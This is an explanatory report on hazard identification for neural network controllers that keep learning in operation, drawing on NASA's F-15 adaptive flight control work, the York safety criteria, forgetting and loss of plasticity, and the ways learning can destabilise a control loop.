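# Hazard identification for neural network controllers that modify themselves in operation

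## What is a controller that modifies itself, and what counts as a hazard?

In hazard identification, safety engineers look for the ways a system could cause harm before it does. For most control systems, they can examine a design that will stay the same after delivery. But some neural network controllers keep changing their own weights, and sometimes their own structure, while they run an aircraft, an engine or another machine. Much of the early work on their safety came from aerospace. NASA tested such controllers on a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s, and safety engineers at the University of York studied what evidence could justify flying one.

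Engineers build controllers that modify themselves because a fixed controller can cope with only a limited range of change in the machine. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes an aeroplane lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep angle without the required transfer of fuel. Its stability changed more than the control system could handle, and the aeroplane departed from controlled flight. A controller that adjusts itself might have kept such an aircraft flyable, but the ability to adjust also creates new hazards.

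### The feedback loop

A feedback loop has four parts. The plant is the machine or process under control, here the aircraft. Sensors measure what the plant is doing. The controller compares these measurements with what the plant should be doing and computes a correction, which actuators such as hydraulic jacks, motors or valves carry out. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

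A common fixed controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It computes its correction from three quantities: the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the rate at which the error is changing. It multiplies each by a number called a gain and adds the results. A higher gain gives a stronger correction for the same error.

A neural network in this loop can replace the controller, estimate a quantity that no sensor measures well, supply the controller with a model of the plant, or add its own correction to that of a conventional controller. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a network of the last kind, in the second-generation F-15 system. The pilot's stick movement went first to a reference model, a short set of equations for how an aircraft that is pleasant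 to fly would respond. A PID controller worked on the difference between that ideal response and the measured one, and the network added a further correction. Dynamic inversion, which runs a simplified model of the aircraft backwards, then converted the desired acceleration into positions for the control surfaces. The network's software ran on a separate research processor without a backup, while the flight computers held limits and safety monitors.

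### Frozen networks and networks that learn online

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and usually passes the sum through a curve that levels off at both ends. The function a network computes therefore depends on its weights and on how its neurons are connected.

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) distinguishes pre-trained networks from online learning networks. A pre-trained network learns from examples with known correct answers, and its weights are fixed before flight. An online learning network continues to change during operation. When the weights are fixed, an engineer can compute the expected output for any input and compare it with the actual output, within a known margin of error. In an online learning network, the expected output for a given input depends on when the check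 is made, because the weights keep changing.

Mackall and colleagues also describe online networks as learning without a teacher. That description fits the network they were considering but fits the later F-15 controller poorly, because that controller's reference model supplies a desired response at every moment. It is better to separate the question of whether a network learns with a teacher from whether it keeps learning in operation, since only the second concerns safety here.

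Online learning can alter a network's weights alone or its structure as well. The Dynamic Cell Structure network in the early F-15 system can alter both. Each of its nodes is a point that stands for a region of the surface the network represents. For a given input, the network finds the nearest node and outputs that node's value. Learning moves that node and its neighbours by a small fraction of their distance from the input. It also strengthens the edges between nodes that are active together, lets unused edges decay, and prunes an edge when the region it belonged to no longer exists. After enough flying, the network may divide the same surface into different regions from those it started with. Mackall and colleagues therefore advise testers to examine the whole boundary of a region rather than just its corners and midpoints, since a small change near the boundary can determine which node's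 value the network outputs.

The two types can also work together, so a system that contains a frozen network can still change in operation. In that early system, a frozen network recalled stored data about the healthy aircraft and passed them to the Dynamic Cell Structure network, which also received estimates calculated from flight measurements.

### One adaptation law, term by term

The adaptation law is the rule that computes each change of the weights from measured errors. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the law for the F-15. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

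dW/dt = −G (Z B + L |Z| W)

and the network's command is:

U = WᵀB

In the second formula, B is the list of basis functions, the quantities the network works with, and W is the list of weights. WᵀB (W-transpose times B) is the sum of the entries of B, each multiplied by its weight.

In the general design, B contains products of inputs from different categories, such as a sensor reading times a pilot command. The flown version left these products out. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that this kept the number of weights down, since many inputs tend to cause larger learning transients (disturbed behaviour while the weights are still changing) and slower settling. In an earlier paper on the same controller, Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues list six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten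 for yaw, for a total of only 23 weights.

Z is the learning signal. The computer forms it from the error e, the gap between the reference model's response and the aircraft's:

Z = k₁∫e dt + k₂e + k₃ de/dt

This has the same form as the PID controller, with learning gains k₁, k₂ and k₃ that depend on the PID gains. The product Z B changes a weight quickly when the error and that weight's input are both large at the same moment, and has no effect on the weight when its input is zero. G has a minus sign in front of it because the controller subtracts the network's command from the rest, so decreasing a weight adds to the correction.

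G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weights change. The computer applies the law 80 times a second. At each step, it multiplies the computed rate of change by the step length, 0.0125 seconds, and adds the result to the old weight.

L is the error-modification term, which Burken and colleagues liken to damping. It pulls each weight back towards zero, and pulls larger weights more strongly. The bars around the second Z mean its size regardless of sign. They are inferred from the term's purpose, because with a plain Z the term would shrink the weights for errors of one sign and inflate them for errors of the other.

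If a single weight's input B stays constant and the error keeps the same sign, the weight levels off at a size of B/L, where the bracket equals zero. With invented values of B = 1, Z = 2, G = 0.5 and L = 0.1, a weight that starts at zero reaches about −0.95 after one second and would level off at −10. Doubling G takes it to about −1.8 after one second but doesn't change the final level. G therefore affects how fast the weight changes, while L limits its eventual size. Without L, the weight would keep growing in size for as long as the error persisted.

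When Z falls to zero, both terms in the law vanish, including the damping, and the weight stays where it is until new errors move it. This matters for safety because the controller does not drift back to its original form once the trouble has passed.

The engineers restrained the learning law in two ways. They used dead zones to switch learning off when errors were small, and set the thresholds at 120 percent of the errors seen when an undamaged aircraft flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in simulation. They also set fixed limits on the size of the weights.

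Learning in this controller is largely retuning in flight. One input to the pitch network is the present error, e. If the fixed controller contributes K e and the network's contribution, w e, is subtracted, the total is (K − w) e. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out that the weights do not change the controller's gains directly, but that a parallel path is mathematically equivalent to changing them. Learning can also create new feedback paths. The pitch network has a weight for angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and when that weight becomes nonzero, the aircraft gains a feedback path from angle of attack to its tail surfaces. Other weights open paths between roll, yaw and pitch. The software's list of connections stays the same, but the loop behaves as though a connection had been added. An engineer who asks only whether the structure can change may therefore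 miss changes in function that the weights alone can produce.

### Where "adaptive" begins

*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, a University of York report (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007), calls a system adaptive if nobody can predict its behaviour from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the state of the hardware, including any failures such as a lost sensor. A network that learns in flight to compensate for a damaged wing is adaptive by this definition, but a controller that measures air pressure and adjusts its commands by a known rule is not, even though it also responds to its surroundings.

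The word "recent" is essential to the definition. The F-15's adaptation law is deterministic, so someone with a record of every input since learning began could in principle recompute each weight. A record of the last few seconds would not be enough, because errors from much earlier in the flight may still affect the weights.

York's engineers concede that it is not practical to draw a "hard" boundary. An ordinary PID controller's output also depends on a long past, because its integral term accumulates errors over time. But the accumulated error only adds to the command, through a gain that an engineer chose and analysed beforehand, whereas an accumulated weight multiplies later inputs and so changes how the controller responds to them. The two controllers therefore differ in how hard their behaviour is to analyse, which is a matter of degree.

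Alexander and colleagues also give a second definition, more useful to a safety engineer, in which adaptive systems are those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading. For example, the program that runs a neural network is ordinary deterministic software, and a team could develop it to the strictest level of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time. That would show that the program executes whatever the network has learned, but not whether what it has learned is safe.

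### Faults, failures and hazards

Safety engineering terms are older than these controllers and easy to confuse. The table defines them in the sense most useful here, with examples from a learning flight controller.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect or abnormal condition in a part | A sideslip sensor drifts away from the true value |
| Failure | The event in which a part or function stops doing what it should | The network's correction no longer reduces the error |
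| Failure mode | The form in which a failure shows itself | The correction jumps, sticks or oscillates |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions | The aircraft rolls back and forth while flying close to another |
| Functional hazard | A hazard from a function that is missing, wrong, late or unintended | Learning takes effect too late after a control surface jams |
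| Operational hazard | A hazard from how, when or by whom the controller is used | The crew switches learning on in conditions that nobody has tested |

The meaning of "hazard" varies between industries and even between documents in the same industry. Some engineers use it only for a state of the whole system, as this report does, while others use it for a faulty part or any source of harm. "Operational hazard" sometimes means any hazard that arises during operation, whatever its cause. If a team doesn't agree on these meanings at the start, its hazard list can mix causes with consequences.

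Two of the examples match real concerns on the F-15. Larson and colleagues report that the designers doubted the quality of the sideslip signal and let the crew choose among several sources for it. The pilot also selected the network, its settings and the flight limits from a cockpit display. If the aircraft left those limits, for instance by descending below 15,000 feet or exceeding 12 degrees angle of attack, the system reverted to the conventional control laws. This reversion guards against some operational hazards as well as faults.

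A hazard does not require a fault. Even when every sensor is accurate and the software executes the adaptation law exactly as written, a persistent error can drive a weight so high that the aircraft begins to oscillate. A hazard analysis that starts from broken parts will miss this problem, so it is best to treat learning as a function in its own right, one that can be absent, incorrect, late or active when it should not be. The F-15's dead zones guarded against the last of these by keeping the networks from adapting to a healthy aircraft.

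Safety work on a control system usually follows a set order, though the names of the steps differ. In preliminary hazard identification, engineers draw up a first list of hazards from the system's concept, experience with similar systems and checklists. In functional hazard analysis (FHA), they work out how each function can fail and grade the severity of the effects. From the graded list they derive safety requirements and allocate them to hardware, software and people. As the design takes shape, they use fault trees to work backwards from a hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis to work forwards from each part's failures to their effects. They then test and analyse the finished system to check whether it meets the requirements. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably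 safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The operator keeps the safety case up to date in service. For adaptive systems, Alexander and colleagues assume that the classical methods will not apply to every part of the operating range. The fault trees and tests describe the controller as it was when it was analysed, but after an hour of learning it may have different gains and new feedback paths.

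## Which hazards exist because the network can change?

An aircraft with a learning controller has the same hazards as one with a fixed controller, such as hydraulic leaks, sensor failures and software mistakes, plus those that learning adds. To find the added hazards, an engineer can ask whether each hazard on the list would remain if the network could no longer change. Hazards that disappear under this freezing test come from learning, and those that remain are usually ordinary hazards that the usual methods can treat, but the test has exceptions.

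### The freezing test and its exceptions

*A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025) reports a quadrotor experiment that added an adaptive network to a conventional attitude controller and applied no outside disturbance, so any odd behaviour had to come from the network. The experiment compared limits of 1, 10 and 100 on the size of the weights. With a larger limit, the weights moved over a wider range before settling and the attitude error shrank more slowly, although the system ended in the same state. A network frozen at zero output would not have caused this delay.

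The answer can depend on when the weights are frozen. Suppose a sideslip sensor drifts and the network learns to command rudder that the aircraft doesn't need. Freezing the weights at delivery would have prevented this false correction, but freezing them after the network has learned it would preserve it. It is therefore best to apply the test both ways, because the first shows whether learning caused the hazard and the second shows whether switching learning off in flight would remove it.

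The test gives a misleading answer when people rely on the controller to learn. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) argues that aircraft need adaptive control to keep their handling qualities after damage. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, writing about NASA's Intelligent Flight Control Systems, also cite slow deterioration over long operations. If such a controller fails to learn after the aircraft loses part of its tail, the aircraft may become unflyable. Freezing the network makes the failure to learn certain, so an engineer who applies the test mechanically would classify the hazard as ordinary and stop examining the learning function. A hazard of adaptation therefore exists because the controller can change itself or because someone relies on it to do so.

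Engineers can measure this reliance by switching learning off. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), researchers attached a 350-gram payload to a real quadrotor, which raised its mass by 35 percent, and flew it in circles and figures of eight with and without adaptation. Only 100 parameters, equal to about 1 percent of the number of weights in the network, could change in flight. The quadrotor also had a fixed inner controller for robustness, so this comparison measures how much the vehicle needs learning in addition to that controller. A team that removed the inner controller would have to repeat the comparison.

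Freezing the weights at their current values can also create a hazard. Suppose damage halves the effect of a control surface, and the network learns to double the controller's gain to compensate. The force on a surface grows with the square of airspeed, so if the aircraft speeds up by 41 percent, the damaged surface regains its original effect. A network that is still learning could lower the gain. But if a safety monitor froze the weights before the aircraft sped up, and nothing else adjusts the gain for airspeed, the loop has twice the gain its designers intended.

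### The York criteria

The freezing test sorts hazards that someone has already thought of. For a starting list, an engineer can use *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Kurd and Kelly break the claim that a network is acceptably safe for its function into four goals, G2 to G5. A later version, also from York, adds the faults that could prevent each goal from being met and the failure modes that would result.

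G2 concerns the function the network computes. The original wording requires this function to be "correctly mapped", while the later wording requires it to be "safely mapped", which allows a network to cover only part of the desired function if engineers have dealt with the hazards of that part. The faults include wrong weights, an unsuitable structure, misplaced connections, and neurons that are active when they should not be. They appear as a wrong output for a valid input, or as jumps in the output over a series of inputs.

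G4 requires the network to tolerate faulty inputs, such as values outside the valid range. Kurd and Kelly treat this goal as optional because some applications can guarantee their inputs. G5 requires that the network produce no hazardous output for any input, and an output limit or monitor can help meet this goal. For both goals, the failure mode is a hazardous or missing output, or one outside a safe region.

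A frozen network can fail any of these three goals. G3 concerns learning and requires the network's observable behaviour to be "predictable and repeatable". The later version lists four faults under G3, each with a failure mode.

| Fault under G3 | Failure mode | Example in a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Learning changes one or more weights so that a safe output becomes hazardous | The output is hazardous for an input that the network formerly handled safely | Learning at low speed spoils the response at high speed |
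| The network adds a neuron and exceeds its memory limit | Memory overflows, which causes a critical failure or breaks the other criteria | The network adds nodes for each new flight condition |
| Internal changes slow the network beyond an acceptable limit | The response time changes by δ, which is more than the permitted τ | The program has more nodes to search at every step |
| The learning algorithm and structure do not suit the task | The network has not learned all the required samples when the available time runs out | The aircraft departs from controlled flight before the correction takes effect |

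The limit τ applies to the change in response time, so designers have to derive it from the spare time in each cycle. The later F-15 controller updated its weights every 12.5 milliseconds. If a growing network with the same cycle compared each input with every node in turn, and each comparison took 20 microseconds, a network of 500 nodes would need 10 milliseconds. That leaves a τ of 2.5 milliseconds. The network would pass a test at delivery with 500 nodes, but it would use up τ by the time it grew to 625.

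NASA's engineers had raised similar concerns by 2002. Mackall and colleagues tell testers to check worst-case memory, data throughput and timing, and to measure how long an online network takes to adapt. They also list repeatability as a measure. The York list links such checks to the failures they are meant to catch.

Whether a network learns in time depends partly on where it starts. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a controller that learns online to keep a machine clear of obstacles. The controller uses a barrier function, a number that is positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The paper compares two settings of the same method, "Online 500" and "Online 2400", and attributes the steadier early behavior of Online 2400 to a warm start. For Online 500, the less prepared network, the lowest barrier value was −0.23 and 1.43 percent of values were negative, compared with −0.01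 and 0.38 percent for Online 2400.

### What "predictable and repeatable" demands

Kurd and Kelly define observable behaviour as the network's outputs for given inputs, regardless of its internal weights. "Predictable" means the behaviour follows from the examples the network has learned. "Repeatable" means that a valid response must not become flawed through later learning. They state that the network must not forget earlier samples as it adapts to a changing environment.

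The demand can be written more exactly. Let f(x, t) be the network's output for input x at time t, and let S(x, p) be the set of outputs that are safe for that input when the plant is in condition p. Repeatability then requires:

if f(x, s) is in S(x, p), then f(x, t) is in S(x, p) for every later time t

This rule allows the weights and the output to change, provided the output stays in the safe set. But it holds the plant's condition fixed, and learning controllers are used because that condition can change. After the aircraft loses half its tail, the same pitch error requires a larger deflection of what is left, so the old response is unsafe even though the weights have not changed.

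This is a problem for G3 because a controller often can't measure the plant's condition directly. If the same input x can occur with a healthy tail and with a damaged one, and no output is safe in both conditions, the network must lose the old response to gain the new one, unless it receives another input that distinguishes the two conditions.

Kurd and Kelly mention the option of allowing learning during development and forbidding it after deployment. The controller then behaves repeatably but cannot learn to compensate for damage. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) takes the opposite approach and deliberately does not try to preserve old knowledge. One experiment changes the friction of a car's rear tyres, and the paper argues that an algorithm still training on outdated experience might keep cornering too fast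 for longer. The paper accepts slower adaptation when an old condition returns. "No forgetting" is therefore too blunt a requirement, and the hazard analysis has to specify which responses the controller must keep and under what conditions it may give them up.

### Forgetting

Forgetting occurs because the same weight affects the output in many situations. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, b₁ and b₂, and its output is w₁b₁ + w₂b₂. In cruise the inputs are (1, 1) and the correct output is 2, so weights of (1, 1) are right. On approach the inputs are (1, 0) and the correct output is 3. Learning on approach raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because its input is zero. When the aircraft returns to cruise, the network outputs 4 instead of 2.

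Weights of (3, −1) would have given the right output in both situations, so the network had the capacity to handle both. It lost the ability to handle one because the experiences came one after the other.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated parking. Three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, trained on perpendicular parking, then diagonal parking at 25 and 50 degrees, then parallel parking, with 500,000 steps per task. Two of them lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. The third, Soft Actor-Critic, stores past experience and trains on it again. It kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, some time after its store of one million samples had filled and new samples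 had begun to replace the oldest. When trained on a random mix of the four tasks instead, all three algorithms did about as well as when they learned each task alone.

For a controller in service, the delay is as troubling as the loss, because a test shortly after conditions changed would have shown the old skill intact, and the failure would have come later with no new change to explain it. This evidence comes only from simulation, with three to five runs for each algorithm and abrupt switches between tasks. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) report a related problem with a real car in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*. They trained a small racing car on four tracks and then moved it to a fifth. When they discarded all its old samples at the move, its performance fell severely within moments and it drove as it had early in training. They then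 kept 5,000 varied samples and accepted some forgetting.

Even small changes in conditions can cause substantial forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relationship between forgetting and task similarity as still unquantified in reinforcement learning. In the parking experiments, turning the parking space from perpendicular to 25 degrees caused a large loss, although the paths into the two spaces are much alike.

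Remedies for a problem in one row of the York table tend to cause a problem in another. Freezing the weights for each old task and enlarging the network for each new one prevents forgetting entirely, but the network then needs more memory with every task. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, can work with constant memory. Nolle and colleagues measured its effect by the average change in success on earlier tasks, from the end of training on each task to the end of all training. Without the method the change was −0.904, close to total loss, and the best setting only improved it to −0.764. When they made the penalty ten times stronger, the benefit of old learning for new tasks halved. They suggest this may be because the penalty makes new learning harder.

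### Loss of the ability to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is dead neurons. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. While the sum is negative, a small change to the incoming weights has no effect on the output, so the learning algorithm does not adjust them. A neuron is dead if the sum is negative for every input the machine meets, because it then adds nothing to the network's output and stops learning.

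Siegert and colleagues counted dead neurons in simulation. In an ordinary network trained on one track after another, the share of dead neurons levelled off slightly above 70 percent. It stayed between 60 and 65 percent in a network that kept resetting its least useful neurons and pulled its weights towards their starting values. Between the fifth and fifteenth minutes of training on a new track, the ordinary network cut its lap time by 0.28 seconds and the network with resets cut its lap time by 0.59 seconds.

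Dead neurons are an unreliable warning sign on their own. A network that Siegert and colleagues pretrained on recorded data had none at the end of fine-tuning but still drove the slowest laps. In the continually trained network, about 18 percent of neurons were dead on the real car, compared with 60 percent in simulation, so a threshold set in simulation would not have transferred. Testing whether the controller can still learn a required correction in the required time measures the hazard more directly.

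The F-15's network could not fail in this way, because it applied a single set of weights to fixed basis functions. But its weight limits and dead zones could also stop learning, and any gate on learning carries the same risk. In *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot developed and kept all three movement patterns a person taught it when the gate's threshold was −8 or lower. At −6.5 or higher, the gate strongly suppressed learning. A designer who tightens a gate to prevent unwanted learning can therefore also disable the learning the crew relies on.

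A network can also learn a wrong response as quickly as a right one. Some flight controllers estimate online how strongly each control surface affects the aircraft and use that estimate to train the network. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the network may learn to push the nose up when it should push it down. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) deals with this by assuming that the estimated signs eventually match the real ones. That is reasonable in a mathematical proof, but a hazard analyst should ask what the aircraft does while the signs are still wrong.

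### Hazards from how people use the controller

Even a sound learning function can be dangerous in the wrong circumstances. An aircraft on its wheels can't roll freely. If the crew switches learning on while taxiing and the pilot moves the stick, the reference model computes a roll that the aircraft can't perform. The error between the computed and actual roll persists, and the weights grow as though the ailerons had failed. After take-off, the network applies that correction to a healthy aircraft. The F-15's altitude floor of 15,000 feet ruled out this case.

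A similar problem can arise between flights. The F-15's adaptation law stops changing the weights when the error reaches zero, so a correction for a jammed surface could remain after the repair unless the software resets the weights. But after a reset, the network has to learn from scratch. On the real racing track, a car that kept what it had learned on other tracks beat an established conventional controller on average after ten minutes, while a car trained from scratch reached a similar lap time after about 50 minutes of training. Earlier learning can also make performance worse. When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order of the parking tasks, the software did worse at the three that followed parallel parking. Two machines of the same design may therefore learn differently because they have done different tasks before.

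The operator may be adapting at the same time as the network. A pilot whose aircraft responds sluggishly soon learns to move the stick further. If the network is also strengthening the response, the two corrections can combine to produce too large a response, and the pilot then backs off while the network is still adjusting. This is reasoning from how the control loop works, not a measured result, but the racing experiments show one way the operator's adaptation can affect the network's. The operator had to hold down a button while the car drove itself, and the learning algorithm received a penalty whenever the operator released it. An operator who grows more tolerant as the car improves therefore changes what the car learns.

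Trusting old test results is also a hazard. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) point out that safety assurance depends on specifying, predicting and verifying correct behaviour before operation. The FAA later warned in its roadmap for artificial intelligence, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, that systems which keep learning may end up "weakening their original safety profile". A crew may fly a manoeuvre because a test report cleared it, even though the controller's weights have changed since the test.

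### Unsafe end states and unsafe transitions

Several of these hazards come from the weights the network ends up with, and others arise while the weights are changing. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, define this difference precisely. They divide a system into a managed part, which does the system's work, and a managing part, which changes the managed part's configuration. An adaptation option is a configuration the system can move to, and it is safe if applying it does not lead or contribute to a hazardous state. An adaptation action is the activity that moves the system to that configuration, and it is safe if no hazard arises from it while it is under way. An adaptation is safe only if all its options and actions are safe.

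One example is a water heater with a PID controller, where the hazard is water leaving at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds. Switching between two safe settings can make the power jump, as some invented numbers show. Suppose steady operation needs 20 percent power, all from the integral term. The accumulated error is then 40 with an integral gain of 0.5, or 10 with a gain of 2, and both settings hold the temperature safely. But if the managing part changes the gain from 0.5 to 2 and leaves the accumulated error at 40, the power jumps to 80 percent. A safe action would also reset the accumulated error to 10 at the same moment.

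In a network that learns online, the transition never quite ends. The F-15 flew on every set of weights its network passed through, so showing that the final set was safe would have covered only one of them. The quadrotor with different weight limits is a mild case, because the limits changed only how it reached the end state.

Diemert and Weber also argue that whether an adaptation uses learning does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. Learning that generates new weights in operation can produce an unsafe option, but they hold that learning that only chooses among PID settings already shown to be safe cannot affect safety, even if it chooses badly. That conclusion also depends on the switching being safe, since rapid switching between individually stable controllers can make a loop unstable. They present the scheme as a concept and acknowledge that their water heater example is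 not enough to validate it.

### The hazards compared

The table lists these hazards, with an ordinary one at the end for contrast. In the last column, "at delivery" means freezing the original weights, and "in place" means freezing the weights after the problem has begun.

| Hazard | Cause | Functional or operational | Result of the freezing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formerly safe response becomes unsafe | Later learning overwrites it | Functional | Disappears at delivery, remains in place |
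| The network applies a false correction | It learned from a faulty sensor or an estimate with the wrong sign | Functional | Disappears at delivery, remains in place |
| The loop oscillates | Learning raises the gains or lets the weights drift | Functional | Disappears at delivery, may remain in place |
| The controller misses its deadline or runs out of memory | The network grows | Functional | Disappears at delivery; in place, growth stops but the damage remains |
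| The plant behaves erratically while the weights change | The transition is unsafe | Functional | Disappears at delivery; in place, the outcome depends on the weights at that moment |
| Compensation for damage comes too late or not at all | Learning is too slow, a gate blocks it, or the network has lost plasticity | Functional | Remains or gets worse either way |
| The correction no longer suits the plant | The plant changes after a monitor or the crew has stopped learning | Operational | Disappears at delivery, but freezing in place causes it |
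| A healthy aircraft takes off with a large correction | The crew switched learning on while taxiing | Operational | Disappears at delivery, remains in place |
| A repaired aircraft flies with weights for the damaged one | The software kept the weights between missions | Operational | Disappears at delivery, remains in place |
| Pilot and controller overcorrect together | Both adapt to the same change | Operational | The network's share disappears at delivery; in place, it stops growing |
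| The crew relies on limits that the tests no longer support | The weights have changed since the tests | Operational | Disappears at delivery; in place, engineers can test again |
| The output is wrong for a rare input | The original training data had a gap | Functional | Remains either way |

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) offers a more general scheme for any component that has learned its function. It sorts hazardous outputs by whether the performance is what validation led engineers to expect, and by whether the output is accurate or in error. An accurate output can still be hazardous. For example, a lane-keeping system may correctly measure its distance from markings that roadworks have made obsolete. An unmanned aircraft may have learned that banking left is the best way to avoid a collision, and do so when the rules of the air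 require both aircraft to bank right. In the two categories where the output is in error, sensor errors make a lane boundary seem further away than it is, or the system misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background.

All of these can happen with a frozen network, and some of the hazards in the table fit the same categories. For example, a forgotten response is an unexpected output with an error. A network that learns from a drifting sensor may reduce the measured error almost to zero, so it is accurate by its own objective but still hazardous.

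The categories that Smith and colleagues propose fit hazards that depend on time less well. They base expected performance on what engineers saw during validation, but later learning can make those observations outdated. Compensation that arrives too late would also count as an output with an error at each moment. An engineer working from that description would look for gaps in the training data or in validation, when the fault may lie in the adaptation gain or the threshold of a gate. Smith and colleagues say that their categories are incomplete and should be used alongside failure modes and effects analysis. For a controller that learns online, that analysis has to include the adaptation law as a part that can fail.

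## How can learning destabilise a control loop?

A control loop is stable if the effects of a disturbance die out, and unstable if they grow. With fixed gains, an engineer can calculate the point where the loop becomes unstable and keep the gains well away from it. Learning can move the gains towards that point. Sensor noise, a steady command or a small error in the model can be enough to cause this, and the plant may run normally until shortly before it fails.

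### A loop with one learning gain

A simple example is a plant that obeys x' = x + u, where x' is the rate of change of x and u is the controller's command. Without control, any small x grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The controller commands u = −k y, where y is the sensor's reading of x and k is the gain. Each command takes effect after 0.1 seconds.

If the gain is frozen, the loop is on the edge of instability when an oscillation can continue at constant size. For an oscillation at ω radians per second, this requires:

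k cos(0.1ω) = 1 and k sin(0.1ω) = ω

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(0.1ω) = ω, whose first positive solution is ω = 15.04. The gain is then k = √(1 + ω²) = 15.08. The frozen loop is stable for gains between 1 and 15.08, which includes k = 5. Below this range the correction is too weak to hold the plant, and above it the correction is too strong for its delay, so an oscillation of about 2.4 cycles per second grows.

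Now let the gain learn by the law k' = 10y², so that k rises until the error is gone. With an accurate sensor and no delay, this works well. If x starts at 1 and k at 5, x decays to zero and k levels off at 6.1.

Suppose instead that the sensor adds noise with a variance of 0.01, so a typical reading is wrong by 0.1. The noise changes too fast for the plant to follow, and x stays near zero. But the square of the noise is never negative, so it raises k by an average of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per second. Starting from 5, k reaches 15.08 after about 100 seconds. The plant then begins to oscillate, which makes y² larger and raises k faster. At k = 16 the oscillation doubles in size about every 1.6 seconds.

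Although x gives little warning, the loop tolerates less and less delay as the gain rises.

| Gain k | Longest delay the frozen loop tolerates | Spare delay beyond 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.280 s | 0.180 s |
| 10 | 0.148 s | 0.048 s |
| 12.5 | 0.120 s | 0.020 s |
| 15.08 | 0.100 s | none |

### What a Lyapunov proof establishes

The law k' = 10y² has a valid stability proof, which follows the method engineers use for most adaptive controllers. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, comparable to stored energy, that is positive whenever the system is away from its target. If it can never increase, the system cannot run away. For this loop, with no delay and no noise, a suitable function is:

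V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/20

The 2 is a gain large enough to stabilise the plant, and any number above 1 would work. The rate of change of V is V' = −x², so V never increases. If x starts at 1 and k at 5, V starts at 0.95, so the size of x can never exceed 1.38 and k can never exceed 6.36.

Sensor noise n adds the term (k − 2)n² to V'. This term is positive when k is above 2, so V can increase and the bound of 6.36 no longer holds. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the same failure for a general class of adaptive controllers. The stability proof for these controllers holds if the disturbance is exactly zero, but a bounded disturbance can make the gains drift without limit. The paper compares this with windup, in which the integral term of a controller keeps growing because an error persists.

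These proofs usually also assume that the designer knows certain facts about the plant. In a common version for computer-controlled systems, these are the number of past values that affect its behaviour, its delay, the sign of the control effect and a lower limit on the size of that effect. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the known delay and sign among the assumptions of the "ideal case". *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) objects that the proof needs a model of the aircraft in every flight condition of interest, and damage may invalidate that model.

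For neural networks, the usual proof also requires that only the output layer's weights change, as in the F-15 controller with its fixed basis functions. *A Historical Perspective* finds very few proofs for networks whose hidden layers also learn, because the output then depends on the weights in a more complicated way.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a bounded error may be unsafe, because its limit, though finite, may exceed what the wing can bear. Jacklin adds that a Lyapunov proof does not guarantee how fast the controller learns, so a damaged aircraft could hit the ground before the error has shrunk. The proof also gives no measure of how far the loop is from instability, whereas a fixed controller has gain and phase margins for this. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate,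 expressed as an angle.

### Drift without persistent excitation

The one-gain law drifts because it can only raise the gain. Laws that can move weights in both directions also drift if the data do not determine where the weights should be. Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. If B is the list of inputs to the weights, there must be a time T and a positive number α such that, for every window of length T:

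∫ B Bᵀ dt ≥ α I

BBᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Under this condition, the data in every window provide at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of weights.

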